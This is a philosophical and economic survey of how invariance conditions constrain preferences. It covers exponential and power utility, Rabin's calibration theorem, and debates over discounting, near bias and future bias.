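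An agent with δ = 1.02 has a negative discount rate and values a reward 2 per cent more for each week she waits. She would postpone a good meal for as long as she could, and with no deadline she would never eat it. Her preferences are still stationary. An endless stream of equally good meals has infinite total utility for her, as it does for an agent with a zero discount rate, so neither can rank endless streams by total utility alone.

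## Adding the same sum to every prize: attitudes to risk

A stationary agent's ranking of dated rewards survives an equal delay. The corresponding demand for money is that her ranking of gambles should survive an equal addition to every prize. Suppose she prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $0 or $100. If someone adds $1,000 to every prize, she must prefer $1,040 to an even chance of $1,000 or $1,100. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, call this condition wealth invariance:

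X ≿ Y if and only if X + w ≿ Y + w, for all gambles X and Y and all sums w.

It is a form of weak invariance. Strong invariance would make her indifferent between any sum and a larger one, so she would not care about money at all.

### From added sums to exponential utility

Let u(x) be the utility of having x dollars, and suppose she always prefers more money. For a fixed sum w, the function u(x + w) ranks gambles as she would rank them with w added to every prize. Under wealth invariance this is also how u(x) ranks them so, as with delayed gambles, the two functions can differ only in their unit and zero:

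u(x + w) = a(w)·u(x) + b(w), where a(w) > 0.

This equation leaves two kinds of utility function.

1. Set u(0) = 0. Putting x = 0 into the equation gives b(w) = u(w), so u(x + w) = a(w)·u(x) + u(w).
2. Exchanging x and w doesn't change the left side, so a(w)·u(x) + u(w) = a(x)·u(w) + u(x). Rearranging shows that (a(x) − 1)/u(x) is the same number k for every x other than zero. Therefore a(x) = 1 + k·u(x).
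3. If k = 0, then u(x + w) = u(x) + u(w). The only increasing solutions are linear: u(x) = cx, with c positive.
4. If k is not zero, substitution gives a(x + w) = a(x)·a(w), the same equation that produced exponential discounting. Then a(x) = e^(−rx) for some nonzero r, and u(x) is a positive multiple of (1 − e^(−rx))/r.

Johann Pfanzagl obtained this result in 1959 from what he called the consistency axiom. Harvey (1987) shows in *Special Conditions on Risk Attitudes* that a much smaller set of comparisons is enough. Each comparison is between keeping x and a gamble that adds an amount h with probability p and otherwise subtracts h. If, for each h, the agent is indifferent at the same p whatever x is, her utility function is linear or exponential. Harvey doesn't need to assume that the function is continuous.

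When r is positive the agent is risk averse, meaning that she would rather have the average prize of a gamble for certain than face the gamble. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt measured this attitude with the coefficient of absolute risk aversion,

A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x),

which is the rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls as she gets richer. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion*, give their approximation that she would pay about ½·A(x)·σ² to exchange a small gamble with variance σ² for its average. For the exponential function A(x) equals r everywhere, so economists say that she has constant absolute risk aversion. If r = 0.001, she would pay about $1.25 to avoid a coin toss for $50, whether she owns a thousand dollars or a million.

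### Multiplying every prize

Now suppose that all amounts are positive and that multiplying every prize by the same factor λ must not change the agent's ranking. Then

u(λx) = a(λ)·u(x) + b(λ).

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the earlier argument applies to utility as a function of log x. It must be linear or exponential in log x, which leaves

u(x) = log x, or u(x) = x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) with ρ ≠ 1.

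Here relative risk aversion, x·A(x), is constant. It equals ρ for the power functions and 1 for the logarithm. An agent with logarithmic utility is indifferent between keeping what she has and an even chance of doubling or halving it, however much she has. Harvey proves a general version for any way of combining amounts that a change of scale g turns into ordinary addition. Utility must then be a linear or exponential function of g(x).

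An agent who accepts both demands must have linear utility on the positive amounts. The first demand makes A(x) equal to r, and the second makes x·A(x) equal to ρ. So rx = ρ for every positive x, which is possible only if both constants are zero. Such an agent cares only about the average prize, so she would give up a guaranteed $1,000,000 for an even chance of $2,000,001 or nothing.

Tyson, in *Preference symmetries, partial differential equations, and functional forms for utility*, provides a general method for derivations of this kind. A continuous symmetry is a family of transformations that starts with leaving everything alone, varies smoothly with a parameter, and never changes a comparison. Differentiating with respect to the parameter gives an equation for the agent's marginal rate of substitution, the rate at which she would trade a little of one good for another. To apply this to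 risk, we can treat the two possible prizes of a gamble as two goods. If it pays x₁ with probability p and x₂ otherwise, the rate is

p·u′(x₁) / ((1 − p)·u′(x₂)).

Adding the same small sum to both prizes must leave this rate unchanged, so A(x₁) = A(x₂) for every pair of prizes. Requiring the rate to stay unchanged when both prizes are multiplied by the same factor gives x₁A(x₁) = x₂A(x₂).

The method needs a continuous family of transformations. If an agent's preferences had to stay the same only when whole dollars were added to every prize, she could have the utility function x + 0.1·sin(2πx), which rises by exactly 1 with each added dollar but is neither linear nor exponential. With several goods, one can also require more than that rankings stay the same when all amounts are multiplied by a common factor. Caradonna and Chambers cite a result that if multiplying each good by its own factor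 never changes a ranking, the only possible continuous and increasing preferences are Cobb–Douglas, whose utility can be written as a weighted sum of the logarithms of the amounts.

### Dollars, cents and units of utility

Multiplying every prize by 100 changes what the agent might win. Counting the same prizes in cents instead of dollars also multiplies the numbers by 100, but the prizes stay the same. An agent with exponential utility and r = 0.001 when prizes are counted in dollars has r = 0.00001 when they are counted in cents, and she makes the same choices. So the fact that it doesn't matter whether we count in dollars or cents does not show that preferences must be invariant when every prize is multiplied.

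Rescaling utility, by contrast, changes neither the prizes nor the units in which we count them. *Retirement Wealth under Fixed Limits* (2017) points out that writers use both −e^(−rx) and 1 − e^(−rx) for exponential utility because they are free to rescale it. The same freedom applies to agents who violate both invariance conditions.

In *How to Compare Different Range Estimations*, Kosheleva and Kreinovich compare methods for estimating the range of a quantity over time. They require that the comparison not depend on the unit of time or the moment at which counting starts. If the starting point doesn't matter, a certain derivative of the utility function must be exponential in time. If the unit also doesn't matter, that derivative must be constant, so utility cannot depend explicitly on time. Their premise is plausible when the zero and the unit are conventions. It is less plausible for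 money, because having no money is not a convention and the agent's own wealth gives her a scale on which a loss is large or small.

### Refusing to risk $763

Constant absolute risk aversion can turn mild caution about small gambles into extreme caution about larger ones. Suppose an agent with exponential utility is just indifferent to a 50–50 chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Then

½·e^(100r) + ½·e^(−110r) = 1,

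which gives r ≈ 0.00091. Measured from her present wealth, her utility is proportional to 1 − e^(−rx), which never exceeds 1 however large the prize. A loss of L reduces it by e^(rL) − 1. This reduction reaches 1 when L = (log 2)/r, or about $763, and no prize can compensate her for an even chance of losing more than that.

| Possible loss | Smallest gain she would accept at even odds |
|---|---|
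| $100 | $110 |
| $400 | $635 |
| $600 | $1,420 |
| $700 | $2,417 |
| $760 | about $5,700 |
| $764 or more | none |

Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that the problem extends beyond exponential utility. His calibration theorem implies that a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser who turns down the $100/$110 gamble at every level of wealth also turns down a 50–50 chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. A simplified proof follows.

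1. She won't risk $100 to gain $110, so the next $110 above her wealth is worth no more to her than the last $100 below it. Per dollar, it is worth at most 10/11 as much.
2. Since she is risk averse, each dollar is worth at least as much to her as the one after it. So each block of $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the block of $110 just below it. This holds at every level of wealth, because she refuses the gamble at every level.
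3. Let the first block above her present wealth be worth V. All the blocks above her wealth together are worth at most V(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11V.
4. The nine blocks below her present wealth come to $990 and are worth at least V(1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹), or about 14.9V. Losing them is worse than any gain is good.

Under wealth invariance, an agent who refuses the gamble once refuses it at every level of wealth, so she meets Rabin's assumption. In another of his examples, which assumes less, someone turns down a 50–50 chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000, and we know only that she is not risk seeking above that level. It follows that with $340,000 she turns down a 50–50 chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

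A utility function with constant relative risk aversion avoids implying the absurd refusals only if it also doesn't imply the small-stakes ones. An agent with logarithmic utility refuses the $100/$110 gamble only if her total wealth is below $1,100. For a person with $300,000 to refuse it, ρ would have to be about 270, whereas economists usually use single-digit values.

### Replies to Rabin

Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano argued in 2006 that the theorem's assumption is false, because people who refuse a small gamble at their present wealth may accept it when they are richer. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the theorem, but the $350,000 version requires consistent refusals only over a limited range of wealth.

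James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied that the theorem is a problem only for people whose utility depends on their total wealth. The axioms of expected utility don't specify what the outcomes are, so an agent could attach utility to income, meaning her gains or losses in a particular choice. From her refusal of one gamble, we can then infer something about her utility function only near zero income. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, tested this with data from Paraguay, combining people's choices in an experiment with a survey of their incomes. Their estimated relative risk aversion averaged slightly under 2 on the assumption that they had to spend their winnings at once, but the estimates were in the thousands on the more realistic assumption that they could save. So attaching utility to income makes their caution reasonable only if they ignore what they could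 do with the money later.

Rabin suspected that the cause was loss aversion, which means giving more weight to losses than to gains of the same size. Someone who counts each dollar lost as two dollars refuses to risk $100 for $110, but she will risk $1,000 for anything over $2,000. This explains her caution about small gambles without implying an absurd refusal of large ones. Safra and Segal's *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (2008) shows that arguments similar to Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility, so dropping expected utility isn't enough on its own.

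Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, combines a gain–loss theory with invariance under both adding and multiplying. For an expected-utility maximiser this combination would leave only linear utility, but other theories have more room. For example, an agent who ranks gambles by their median prize satisfies both conditions. Charles-Cadogan considers gambles that yield a gain z with probability p and otherwise a loss of size y, and concludes from six assumptions that their value has the form

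p·v(z) − (1 − p)·(v′(z)/l′(y))·l(y),

where v and l are utility functions for gains and losses. As the prize grows, v′(z) falls and the loss counts for less, so a large enough prize can make the gamble acceptable.

This blocks Rabin's conclusion, but one of the six assumptions is already that the loss term becomes negligible compared with a large prize. The formula also doesn't guarantee the invariance. If v(x) and l(x) are both 1 − e^(−x), an even chance of gaining or losing 1 is exactly as good as a 21.2 per cent chance of gaining 2 and a 78.8 per cent chance of losing 1. Doubling all the gains and losses makes the second gamble better.

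### A dollar means more to the poor

Few people think rationality requires either invariance condition. A symmetry argument needs the premise that the transformation gives no reason to change a preference, but extra money changes how a loss would affect someone. Daniel Bernoulli made this point in 1738 with a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. He thought a very poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. His example relies on the idea that each further ducat adds less utility than the one before. The economist Yvan Lengwiler notes that this idea is older than the marginalist school usually associated with it. Under exponential utility, each further ducat also adds less utility, but the two men can differ only if they have different values of r. *Retirement Wealth under Fixed Limits* gives this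 as the main reason many consider the function unrealistic.

Multiplication fits Bernoulli's example better, because constant relative risk aversion makes people more willing to take a given gamble as they get richer. But rationality doesn't require constant relative risk aversion either. Someone who needs $10,000 a year to survive may reasonably stake a tenth of a $100,000 income but refuse to stake a tenth of an $11,000 income.

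The best argument for wealth invariance concerns people who make several choices separately. In an example Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, many people prefer a sure gain of $240 to a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. They also prefer a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together these choices give them a 25 per cent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given them a 25 per cent chance of gaining $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in each case.

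The two preferences violate wealth invariance. Adding $1,000 to every result in the second choice turns it into a choice between a 25 per cent chance of $1,000 and a sure $250. The same people therefore prefer this gamble to the equivalent of a sure $250 in the second choice, but prefer a sure $240 to the gamble in the first. Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker showed in 2009 that anyone who makes choices separately and violates wealth invariance can end up with results of this kind.

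Mu and colleagues extend the argument to organisations. They imagine a bank where one employee trades contracts on lean hogs and another buys insurance for the building. If neither knows what the other is doing, their combined choices are sure to avoid such results only if both follow the same rule. That rule must value a gamble by an average of the sums that agents with constant absolute risk aversion would accept in its place. This is a good reason for a bank to give its employees such a rule. But a single person can avoid the problem by considering her choices together. Any utility function that increases with her total wealth will then rank the better combination higher.

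## Caring equally about all times

An extra $1,000 can change how much a loss would hurt someone, but it is less clear what an extra week of waiting changes. Many philosophers hold that waiting makes no difference in itself, so a rational person should be indifferent between having a given pleasure sooner or later. This requirement is strong invariance under delay. Stationarity is weaker, since it requires only that delaying two options equally does not change how she compares them.

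Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that he should care as much about his feelings a year from now as about his feelings a minute from now. Frank Ramsey helped invent the theory of discounted utility, but in a 1928 paper on saving he called discounting "ethically indefensible". John Rawls held in 1971 that the mere fact that something comes earlier or later is no rational ground for caring more or less about it. In *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, Callender quotes Ramsey and Rawls, along with a more recent formulation by David Brink, on which the timing of goods and harms within a life matters only if it affects the value of that life.

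Defenders of neutrality let timing matter indirectly. Sidgwick added the condition that he could be equally sure of both feelings, and Rawls allowed for changes in a person's situation and capacity for enjoyment. Someone who expects to be too frail for a climbing holiday in forty years can therefore reasonably want it now. Under neutrality, she can also reasonably prefer $100 today to $100 next year, because she could invest the money. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene cites John Broome's distinction between discounting commodities, for which there are often good reasons, and discounting well-being.

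Brink's formulation even lets the order of events matter. Someone who added up her well-being at each moment would be indifferent between a life that went from poverty to wealth and the same life in reverse. Brink allows a person to prefer the first, because that preference doesn't depend on which part of her life is present, so she can hold it at every age.

### A discount rate of zero

Callender states a condition called strict temporal neutrality and illustrates it with cars. Someone who prefers a red car to a blue one must prefer the red car whenever either would arrive, even if the blue one came immediately and the red one in a hundred years. She must also keep this preference throughout her life. In symbols,

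(x, t) ≿ (y, r) if and only if (x, t′) ≿ (y, r′),

for all rewards x and y and all dates t, r, t′ and r′, whenever she makes the two comparisons. Callender's own formula is weaker, because x and y always arrive on the same date as each other. An exponential discounter satisfies that formula at any discount rate, so the example of the cars requires the stronger condition given here.

The stronger condition forces the discount rate to zero:

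1. Any reward on a given date is as good as itself, so (x, t) ≿ (x, t).
2. By strict neutrality, (x, t′) ≿ (x, r′) for any two dates t′ and r′. This holds in both directions, so the agent is indifferent between receiving x on one date and receiving it on the other.
3. If she discounts exponentially, δ^t′·u(x) = δ^r′·u(x) for all dates. When u(x) is not zero, this is possible only if δ = 1, which means ρ = 0.

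Even a low positive discount rate violates the condition. Suppose the red car is worth twice as much as the blue one when both arrive today, and she discounts by 1 per cent a year. The red car arriving in a hundred years is then worth about 0.74 times as much as the blue car arriving today, so she chooses the blue one.

Callender suspects that nobody can argue for a zero discount rate without abandoning Humeanism, and this seems right. An exponential discounter with a positive rate has preferences that are complete, transitive, time-consistent and weakly invariant under delay, so a Humean has no inconsistency to criticise.

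Greene concludes that constant discounting at a positive rate is an unstable compromise. If we can criticise the content of preferences, we should demand a zero rate, and if we can't, we should permit non-exponential discounting too. Greene says that defending a constant positive rate with the arguments of Sidgwick and Rawls is like defending a flat tax with an anarchist's argument that taxation is theft. The comparison is fair, since anyone who accepts that mere timing gives no reason for a preference has no reason to stop at a constant positive rate.

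### Near bias and future bias

A person is near-biased if, other things being equal, she prefers good experiences to come sooner and bad ones to come later. She is future-biased if she prefers good experiences to be in her future and bad ones to be in her past. Discounting future pleasures at a positive rate is a form of near bias.

Derek Parfit illustrated future bias with a thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty, 2015) describes a version in which you wake up in hospital with no memory of yesterday. A nurse tells you that your operation either took place yesterday and lasted four hours, or is due tomorrow and will last one hour. Most people would hope they had already had the longer operation.

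We can measure the strength of this bias by the weight β that a person gives to an hour of past pain, compared with an hour of future pain. She wants

(hours of future pain) + β·(hours of past pain)

to be as small as possible. If she is neutral, β = 1 and she hopes for the one-hour operation. Dougherty's character Victoria regards five hours of past pain as no worse than one hour of future pain, so her β is 0.2. For her, the four-hour operation counts as 0.8 hours, and she hopes to have had it. Someone with β = 0 would prefer any amount of past pain to the slightest pain to come.

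Future bias makes a person's preferences change as time passes. The day before either operation could happen, Victoria would have hoped for the one-hour operation. Two days later she hopes for the other, although she has learned nothing new about how much either would hurt.

Many philosophers consider near bias irrational but future bias permissible or even required. *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* (Latham, Miller and colleagues, 2024) calls this combination normative hybridism. Someone who postpones a dentist's appointment at the cost of a worse toothache seems weak-willed, while someone who shrugged on hearing that their operation was still to come would seem odd.

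### The argument from arbitrariness

The main argument against both biases is that they are arbitrary. Sidgwick already used it against near bias, and Meghan Sullivan defended it more recently in the book *Time Biases* (2018). Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, sets out a version of it for near bias:

1. At any given time, a rational agent's preferences are insensitive to arbitrary differences. A difference is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another.
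2. The difference between an experience in the near future and one in the distant future is arbitrary.
3. A near-biased agent's preferences are sensitive to that difference.
4. So near bias is irrational.

This becomes an argument against future bias if we replace the near and distant future with the past and the future. The first premise resembles Broome's requirement of indifference. It allows a preference for chocolate over vanilla, because someone with that preference enjoys chocolate more, and enjoyment is a reason for the preference.

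Sullivan describes the first premise as an elementary requirement of consistency. Podgorski disagrees, because preferring apples to oranges for no reason is not inconsistent in the way that a cycle of preferences is. The premise requires a justification for each preference, and Humeans think that no preference needs one.

Other philosophers reject the premise without being Humeans. Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson argue that some grounds for a preference are neutral, so that reason neither supports nor forbids acting on them. Callender gives the example of someone who can go to the opera this month or next and, all else being equal, feels inclined to go this month. This seems harmless, but she may only be picking a month without preferring either. If she would give up her good seat for a bad one to go this month, she has a preference, and the example supports Lowry and Peterson less clearly.

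The second premise can also be disputed. On some theories of well-being, getting what you want is good for you. If a woman wants her pleasures early, having them early satisfies her desire, which gives her a reason to prefer having them early. She could not have originally based her preference on this reason, because the preference created the reason, but Podgorski points out that she could come to base her preference on it later.

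An appeal to self-interest does not avoid these difficulties. A near-biased person accepts less pleasure over her life as a whole, but so does someone who gives up her weekends to help strangers or paint pictures, and doing that is not irrational. A critic who permits these sacrifices has to explain why timing, unlike art, is not worth a sacrifice, which requires the argument from arbitrariness again.

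Latham and colleagues distinguish this general argument from what they call preference-pattern arguments. The general argument is against any sensitivity to timing, so if it works, it applies to both biases. In a preference-pattern argument, the objection is that the bias varies with some other irrelevant factor. For example, Brink thought that people are future-biased about pain but not about disgrace, and about their own pain but not the pain of distant others. If neither distinction matters, the variation suggests that something other than reasons produces the bias. Philosophers have used preference-pattern arguments mainly against future bias, but these arguments would also apply to near bias if both biases varied with the same irrelevant factor.

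### Can anyone isolate a pure time preference?

A pure time preference is a preference about when something happens, independent of anything else. Callender doubts that real people have any. Everyone knows that they will age and die, and that their capacity for enjoyment will change. The physical processes behind ageing are so closely tied to the direction of time that separating the two would require imagining a world very unlike ours. Callender doubts that the preferences we would have in such a world matter here. Moving everything in the actual world a year later would leave ageing in place, but it would only rename the dates. Callender compares time with space. People want to live near hiking trails and far from rubbish dumps because of the views and the smells, and nobody looks for a pure preference about distance.

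Greene replies that the argument from arbitrariness doesn't need pure time preferences, because a preference can be irrational even if only one of the reasons for it is irrational. Suppose someone prefers a fish-and-chip shop because it is cheap and because it is likely to give her food poisoning. The low price does not make the second reason any better. Similarly, someone may choose one cookie now over two tomorrow partly because tomorrow's cookies are uncertain and partly because she wants one sooner.

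Suppose a cookie is worth 1 to her when she eats it, and she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that tomorrow's two cookies will never appear. Waiting then has an expected value of 1.6. If only uncertainty and nearness affect her choice and she still takes the single cookie today, she must value tomorrow's pleasure at no more than 62.5 per cent of today's.

Callender objects that the grounds may not be separable in this way. A fan who skips a baseball game because the stadium is too far away seems to have distance as one of his grounds, but he cares about it only because of the traffic and would go if he could travel there instantly. The example shows that an apparent preference for nearness can consist entirely of other concerns, but not that every such preference does. Greene suggests testing whether a preference would change if nearness stopped being one of its grounds. The fan's preference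 would not change as long as the traffic stayed the same, but the preference of someone who simply wants her cookie sooner might change.

Smartt adds that a preference can be arbitrary because it gives a relevant consideration too much weight. Waiting for a doughnut is mildly unpleasant, which is a reason to want it today. But on Smartt's reading of Sullivan's principle, a person who greatly overestimates the unpleasantness also violates it. This extension seems less secure, since that person has a false belief about waiting, and even Humeans can criticise a preference that rests on a false belief.

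Smartt argues more convincingly that difficulty in finding out what people prefer does not refute a rule about what they should prefer. Economists can redescribe cyclic preferences until the cycle disappears, but few conclude that cycles are rational. The difficulty of identifying preferences does limit what experiments can establish, and Greene agrees that nobody has yet proved that nearness itself influences people's choices.

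### Weaker ties to a distant self

The best-known defence of near bias is to reject the second premise by pointing to psychological connections, such as shared memories, values and intentions. If these connections weaken over time, a person might reasonably care less about her distant future. Arif Ahmed objected that this could justify only an exploitable form of discounting. Podgorski questions whether it justifies discounting pleasure at all.

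Jeff McMahan supports the defence with an example. A twenty-year-old has a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more years but erase her memories and radically change her character. The years after treatment would be better on their own than her whole life without it. McMahan thinks most people would doubt that taking the treatment is rational. If they doubt it because she would be only weakly connected to her later self, and all the years are equally good, each year after the treatment must count less than a twelfth as much as a year without it.

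Podgorski replies with a case about pain. Jekyll needs a painful operation and must also take a pill that will suspend his memories and alter his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill, or two hours while the pill is working. A discount anywhere near as steep as a twelfth would make the two-hour operation the better choice for him, though it is clearly worse. Podgorski suggests that people hesitate over McMahan's treatment because they want to achieve their present goals. Someone with unfinished projects and a family she loves can hesitate for that reason without thinking that her later pleasures matter less.

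Even if connections mattered for pleasure, they wouldn't support near bias in general. A student about to go through a brief and extreme political phase may have more in common with herself in ten years than with herself next month. On this view, she should care less about next month than about ten years from now.

### Is the past different from the future?

Defenders of future bias need a difference between past and future that gives a reason for the preference. One candidate is that we can affect only the future, but people also prefer pleasures to be in the future when they have no control over them. Another, which goes back to Arthur Prior's work in 1959, is that time really passes. Podgorski reviews the main theories of time and finds that few would help defend future bias.

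| Theory | What exists | Experiences it might favour |
|---|---|---|
| Static view | All times equally | None |
| Presentism | Only the present | Present ones |
| Moving spotlight | All times, with the present special | Present ones |
| Growing block | Past and present | Past and present ones over future ones |
| Shrinking block | Present and future | Present and future ones over past ones |

Only the shrinking block theory favours the future over the past, and hardly any philosophers accept it. Its defenders would also have to explain why a future pain matters more than a past one when nobody is feeling either now.

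Podgorski thinks several of these theories better support present bias, the preference for good experiences to be happening now. But every experience is present when it occurs. A neutralist can reply that an experience matters because someone feels it when it occurs, and that this is equally true of experiences at all times.

A time-travel example suggests that the metaphysics of time does not explain why people care more about their future than their past. A patient can have a one-hour operation tomorrow, or travel to the Middle Ages and have a two-hour operation there. Most people would choose the first, even though the second lies in the world's past. They seem to care about what is ahead in their own experience. T. Karhu proposes that this order matters because a person's later experiences depend on her present ones, while her earlier experiences do not. That difference is real, but Podgorski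 sees no reason for it to affect how much we care. Teachers shape their students' beliefs, but that alone gives them no reason to care more about their students than about their own teachers.

Brink suggests that future bias seems so reasonable because anticipating pain is itself painful. A patient who learns that her operation is over is therefore also spared the dread. Brink reports that his sympathy for future bias weakens when he sets this dread aside. His explanation is plausible for operations, but it doesn't cover the disappointment people feel when a long-awaited holiday is over.

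### Choices that depend on the past

Dougherty argued in 2011 that future bias can leave a person worse off if she is also averse to risk, even though nobody can choose to move a pain into the past. Podgorski presents the argument with a patient called Dolores, who is equally likely to have a two-hour operation on Monday or a one-hour operation on Wednesday. By Tuesday, she will have forgotten whether she had the Monday operation.

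Before Monday, a doctor offers her an unpleasant-tasting pill that would shorten the Monday operation by ten minutes and lengthen the Wednesday one by ten. She takes it to narrow the gap between the two possible amounts of pain. On Tuesday she counts only future pain, so the possibilities are no pain or seventy minutes of it. The doctor offers a second pill, which would shorten a Wednesday operation by ten minutes but cause ten minutes of pain on Wednesday if she has already had the Monday one. She takes that pill too.

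| Operation | Pain without pills | Pain after the first pill | Pain after both pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 120 minutes | 110 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Wednesday | 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 60 minutes |

Whichever operation Dolores has, she has swallowed two unpleasant pills for nothing. However, this result requires both risk aversion and future bias, and a defender of future bias could blame the risk aversion. Dolores also makes the two choices at different times with different preferences. Someone who wants apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday can also lose money by trading back and forth, but we don't usually call a change of taste irrational.

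Podgorski suggests a way to distinguish the two cases. A person who becomes less ambitious after having children may think that her earlier priorities were mistaken. A future-biased person can hardly regard her bias as a mistake when she will have the same bias tomorrow. So she may be committed, at a single moment, to endorsing all the preferences that together make her exploitable. The same argument could apply to non-exponential near bias. But endorsing a preference can't just mean wanting to have it. Someone who cares most about today's pleasure but equally about all later days should want to be neutral next year, because that would make her future choices fit her present preferences.

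Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argued in 2015 that future bias leads to absurd plans. In their example, Jack has won a restaurant meal and can schedule it for any night in the coming week.

1. If he eats before the last possible night, his future bias will make him regret the choice afterwards, because he will wish the meal were still to come.
2. If he chooses the last possible moment, he will never regret it.
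3. A fully informed person may rationally avoid an option she knows she will regret in favour of one she will never regret.
4. So Jack may rationally wait until the last moment, even if the meal will be worse then.
5. Such a delay is absurd, so future bias is irrational.

Podgorski objects to the second premise. If the last meal is worse, Jack will regret the choice as soon as he makes it, while both meals are still in the future. If the meals are equally good, waiting for the last one isn't absurd.

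Richard Pettigrew's example of two pills counts against the third premise. A diner chooses between the pills, each of which comes with a dessert. The first comes with lemon sorbet and would make him love the sorbet, but love chocolate ice cream even more. The second comes with chocolate ice cream and would make him hate both desserts, but the ice cream slightly less. Only the second option avoids regret, but it leaves him eating something he hates.

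In 2015, Dougherty gave new cases that require neither risk aversion nor a rule about regret. In one, Victoria chooses between an hour of sunbathing and an hour of mowing. A tidy lawn is worth 15 to her, an hour of sunbathing 10, and an hour of mowing −10. Past pleasures and pains count a fifth as much to her as future ones, so before the hour she prefers sunbathing, but afterwards she prefers to have mowed.

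| Option | Value beforehand | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbathing | 10 | 2 |
| Mowing | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 − 2 = 13 |

In another case, Victoria decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be her fair share. After five hours, her past discomfort counts as one future hour, so by her own measure she still owes four. If she keeps recalculating, her total approaches 25 hours. Dougherty regards these shifting exchange rates as irrational. A defender of future bias could reply that Victoria's mistake here is to measure her contribution by how much she now minds it. The sunbathing case is harder to explain away, because her regret follows from the bias alone. Dougherty grants that many people will still trust their intuition about the hospital more than any single argument, but hopes that several arguments together will weaken it.

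### Preferring whatever comes earlier

Saad (2023), in *The Sooner the Better*, argues that rationality requires a different kind of bias. Other things being equal, we should prefer good events to happen earlier and bad events later, whether they are past or future. The argument starts from the growing block theory, on which an event becomes part of reality when it happens and remains so for as long as time lasts. If time is finite, eating a bowl of blueberries this morning will have been part of reality for longer than eating one this afternoon. Given Amplification, Saad's principle that an event has more value or disvalue the longer it will have existed, eating the blueberries in the morning is better.

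Saad's argument requires only that a person give these claims some chance of being true, and a better chance than claims that would favour later events. Most other theories of time favour neither earlier nor later events, and Saad considers the shrinking block theory, which would favour later ones, less plausible than the growing block theory. The earlier bowl therefore has a slightly higher expected value. The argument supports a preference only between events that are otherwise equally good, and Saad denies that it justifies a discount rate. Saad's reasoning also implies that a past pleasure is better than an equal future one, which is the reverse of future bias.

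Podgorski replies that Amplification rests on a confusion between how long an event exists and how long it goes on. A longer massage contains more pleasure, but once a massage is over, it gains no more by remaining part of the past. This seems right, and it removes most of Amplification's appeal. Saad could answer that a very small chance is enough, but a preference based on so small a chance would rarely affect a real decision.

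Podgorski concludes that neither side has a convincing theoretical argument. The attempts to justify near and future bias fail, so both biases are as vulnerable to the charge of arbitrariness as a special dislike of pain on Mondays. Whether that charge succeeds depends largely on whether something like Humeanism is true. Podgorski adds that direct intuitions about particular cases may be the best evidence available, so it is important to know where they come from.

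### Experiments on time bias

Experiments have confirmed that people tend to prefer a painful operation to be in the past, often even when it was more painful than the future alternative. They have not supported Brink's claims about when this bias appears. Latham and colleagues report that recent studies found no difference between people's preferences about themselves and about others, or between their preferences about pleasure and pain and those about other goods. People were more future-biased about bad events than about good ones, and near-biased people were moderately more likely to be future-biased too.

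Latham and colleagues designed two experiments to test whether both biases vary with the same factors. In the first, participants imagined that they had taken a pill three months earlier to prevent a fatal disease. The pill would cause three days of intense pain, intense pleasure, depression and sadness, or euphoria and happiness at some point within a year of taking it. Each participant read about only one of these side effects. They imagined waking up after a restless night, momentarily unable to remember whether the side effect had already happened.

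The researchers recruited 583 people in the United States through an online marketplace and paid them $1 each. They excluded 342 who failed to follow the instructions or answered check questions wrongly, leaving 241. One set of questions measured near bias by asking participants whether they would rather learn that the side effect would come tomorrow, would rather learn that it would come in five months, or had no preference. Another set measured future bias. The second experiment compared different kinds of sensation, such as touch and taste.

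A neutralist could use one preference-pattern argument against both biases if both depend on whether an event is good or bad, or on what kind of experience it is. The biases need not vary in the same direction. Psychologists have often found that people discount future gains more steeply than future losses, but future bias is stronger for bad events.

But no experiment can show that such a factor is irrelevant, and someone might think that pain deserves special treatment because it requires a response. The design also compares groups who read different stories, so a difference between the groups would not show that any individual treats pain and pleasure differently. The preference-pattern argument would not apply to a person whose bias was equally strong for every kind of experience, though the general argument still would.

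Experiments could also support time bias, if preferences that nearly everyone shares deserve some presumption of being rational. Podgorski notes, however, that existing studies have measured people's preferences, not their judgements about which preferences are rational. A participant who hopes her pain is over may still think, on reflection, that she ought not to care whether it is past or future.

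## Indifference to pain on future Tuesdays

Nearly everyone prefers pain to be in the past, so calling that preference irrational goes against a common intuition. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes an attitude to time that nobody has and that most people immediately find irrational. A man cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he cares about his pains and pleasures as much as on any other day. Until then, he prefers great suffering on that Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day, so he would book a painful operation for next Tuesday to avoid a much less painful one on Wednesday.

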